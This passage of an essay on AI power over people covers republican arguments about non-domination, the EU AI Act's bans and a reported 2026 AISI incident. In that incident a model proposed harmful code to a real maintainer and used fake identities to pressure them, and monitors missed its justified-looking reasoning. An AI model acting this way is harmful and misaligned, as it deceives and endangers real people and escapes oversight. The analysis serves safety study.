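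Heitzig and Potham's measure captures part of the harm from power that an AI has but doesn't use, because taking precautions against what the AI might do can make people less able to reach their goals. The measure would show no loss, however, for someone who trusted the AI and took no precautions, even though Pettit would say that the AI dominated them.

The more modest of the two main replies to Sparrow is that power over people is acceptable if they can hold it to account. Pettit himself thinks a state can have great power over its citizens without dominating them, provided they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, remove the government. Bales suggests that AI systems could similarly set up institutions that limit their members' power over people or make it legitimate. This might happen if some systems cared about human flourishing and others didn't. A republican would then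 ask whether people could overrule those institutions.

The bolder reply is that some losses of freedom aren't bad. Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* reports the view of Professor Luck, who compares a benevolent superintelligence with a god. Luck accepts that such a being might reduce our freedom, but he argues that this loss would not make its existence bad if the being were "the right kind of agent", meaning one that would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping enough power to interfere for the right reasons.

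Suppose a benevolent AI allocates hospital beds in two cities and makes the same excellent decisions in both. Nobody can challenge it in the first city, but in the second, a panel of doctors and patients can reverse any decision and the council can replace the AI. A republican would object only to the first arrangement. Luck's argument suggests that the first might be acceptable too, if the AI is the right kind of agent. An inspector couldn't tell the cities apart from their records, and would have to find out what would happen if the panel reversed a decision the AI thought was right.

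Much of the disagreement depends on whether people could keep such a check. Sparrow assumes, following the literature on superintelligence, that a sufficiently intelligent system could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If so, the AI in the second city would obey the panel only as long as it chose to, and both cities would be in the same position. The assumption fails for weaker systems, so for them the republican argument supports appeals, working off-switches and independent oversight rather than a halt to research. The argument still gives a reason to stop an AI from keeping compromising messages about officials, since nobody can appeal against a threat they don't know is coming.

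### What the EU's AI Act limits

The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, regulates specific uses of AI according to their risk. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starts in December 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the simplification measures that Parliament approved in June kept the law's main provisions.

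The bans and the uses that the Act classes as high-risk can be sorted roughly by target:

| Part of the Act | Closest target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities | Power over people | They concern how a system gets people to act |
| Bans on social scoring and on predicting individuals' crimes | Power over people | They limit how institutions can use AI to judge and treat people |
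| Bans on certain kinds of facial recognition, biometric sorting and emotion recognition | Power over people | They limit information that the police, employers or schools could use to control people |
| Ban on generating abusive sexual material | Power to act | It forbids systems that produce a certain kind of output |
| High-risk uses in exams, recruitment and credit scoring | People's own power to act | These decisions affect who can study, work or borrow |
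| High-risk uses in transport and surgery | People's own power to act | A failure could injure or kill people |

The sorting is not exact, since a ban on emotion recognition at work, for example, both protects what employees can do and limits what employers can make them do. But most of the bans have more to do with control over people than with how capable a system is. In many cases, an employer, a school or a police force would gain the power by using AI.

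The ban on manipulation comes closest to directly limiting an AI's power over people. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions, all of which must hold. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This must aim to materially distort people's behaviour or have that effect, and it must cause harm or be reasonably likely to. Distorting behaviour is close to power in Dahl's sense, but the conditions about technique and harm exclude most ordinary influence, such as an honest warning that changes someone's mind without using a forbidden technique.

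The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone, because the effect is enough. This matters for learning systems, which might come to use deceptive messages because they work, without any designer having planned it. Dowding's definition of social power, by contrast, covers only deliberate influence. The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and amendments from the Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive ones. The Bundesnetzagentur says the bans on manipulation and exploitation are meant to prevent AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends".

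The manipulation ban handles the voter case best of the four test cases, because it separates honest persuasion from deceit. It would still have to treat a distorted vote as a harm, and that harm is harder to establish than a financial loss. The ban permits the power station and, like any limit on power over people, does not cover the farmland. It also does not cover the compromising messages as long as the AI does nothing with them, because it applies only to systems that use certain techniques, not to every system that could. Even an open and truthful threat might fall outside the ban, though other laws forbid blackmail.

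A republican would find this too weak, but a law against capacities would be hard to enforce. Almost any capable language model could deceive somebody, so banning the capacity to deceive would nearly ban the models themselves. A narrower rule could forbid an AI system from keeping material useful mainly for blackmail, just as some laws forbid people from carrying certain weapons.

### An AI that pressured a software maintainer

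In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government, gave several models a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs, its model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

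In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a harmful change to a real open-source program unrelated to the exercise. It then created fake identities to pressure the program's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and reported that the model did all this to complete its task. The model was looking for a piece of data and pressured the maintainer as a means of getting it.

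A measure of the model's power over the maintainer might not have flagged the incident, since the pressure didn't work, but a rule against attempts to deceive or pressure people would have applied. AISI had given no such instruction, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed one. But such a rule works only if the model recognises who is a person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's later study of the incident, found that Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as simulated, for bad reasons. For example, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file in their projects.

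Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the situation with simulated tools, so that nobody could come to harm. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run they observed, although when asked directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore made attacks much less common, but it is not enough to rely on alone.

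Limits on power to act don't depend on the model's judgement about who is real. In a further test with 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs. When it didn't, the main stated reason was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an email account. Such obstacles may stop fewer attacks as models improve. Opus 4.8, a less capable model from the same company, made the attempt in only 8 per cent of runs, and its stated reasons for not doing so were also mostly practical obstacles.

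The newer Opus 5 made the attempt in 1 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. Both mostly said they held back because an attack would be harmful or outside the task. This looks like progress in getting models to respect a limit on power over people. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

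People's own power to act stopped the attack in July. The maintainer had the authority to reject changes, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage. A rule that requires human approval for important changes protects this kind of power. It can't be the only safeguard, because the fake identities were an attempt to get that approval by deception. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance kept the attempt from succeeding.

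AISI has since decided that evaluators must justify internet access each time rather than have it by default. It is also building finer network controls and adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. A test with less access may show less of what a real attacker could do, so AISI hopes to keep its tests as realistic as it can. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

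Monitoring that relies on the model's own account of its actions can fail for the same reason as a rule against pressuring people. After a similar incident at Anthropic, the company concluded that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified. A block on the website where the maintainer worked would have worked even if the model had wrongly concluded that the maintainer wasn't real and the monitor had relied on that conclusion. That is a good reason to keep some limits on power to act, even in rules meant mainly to protect people from control.
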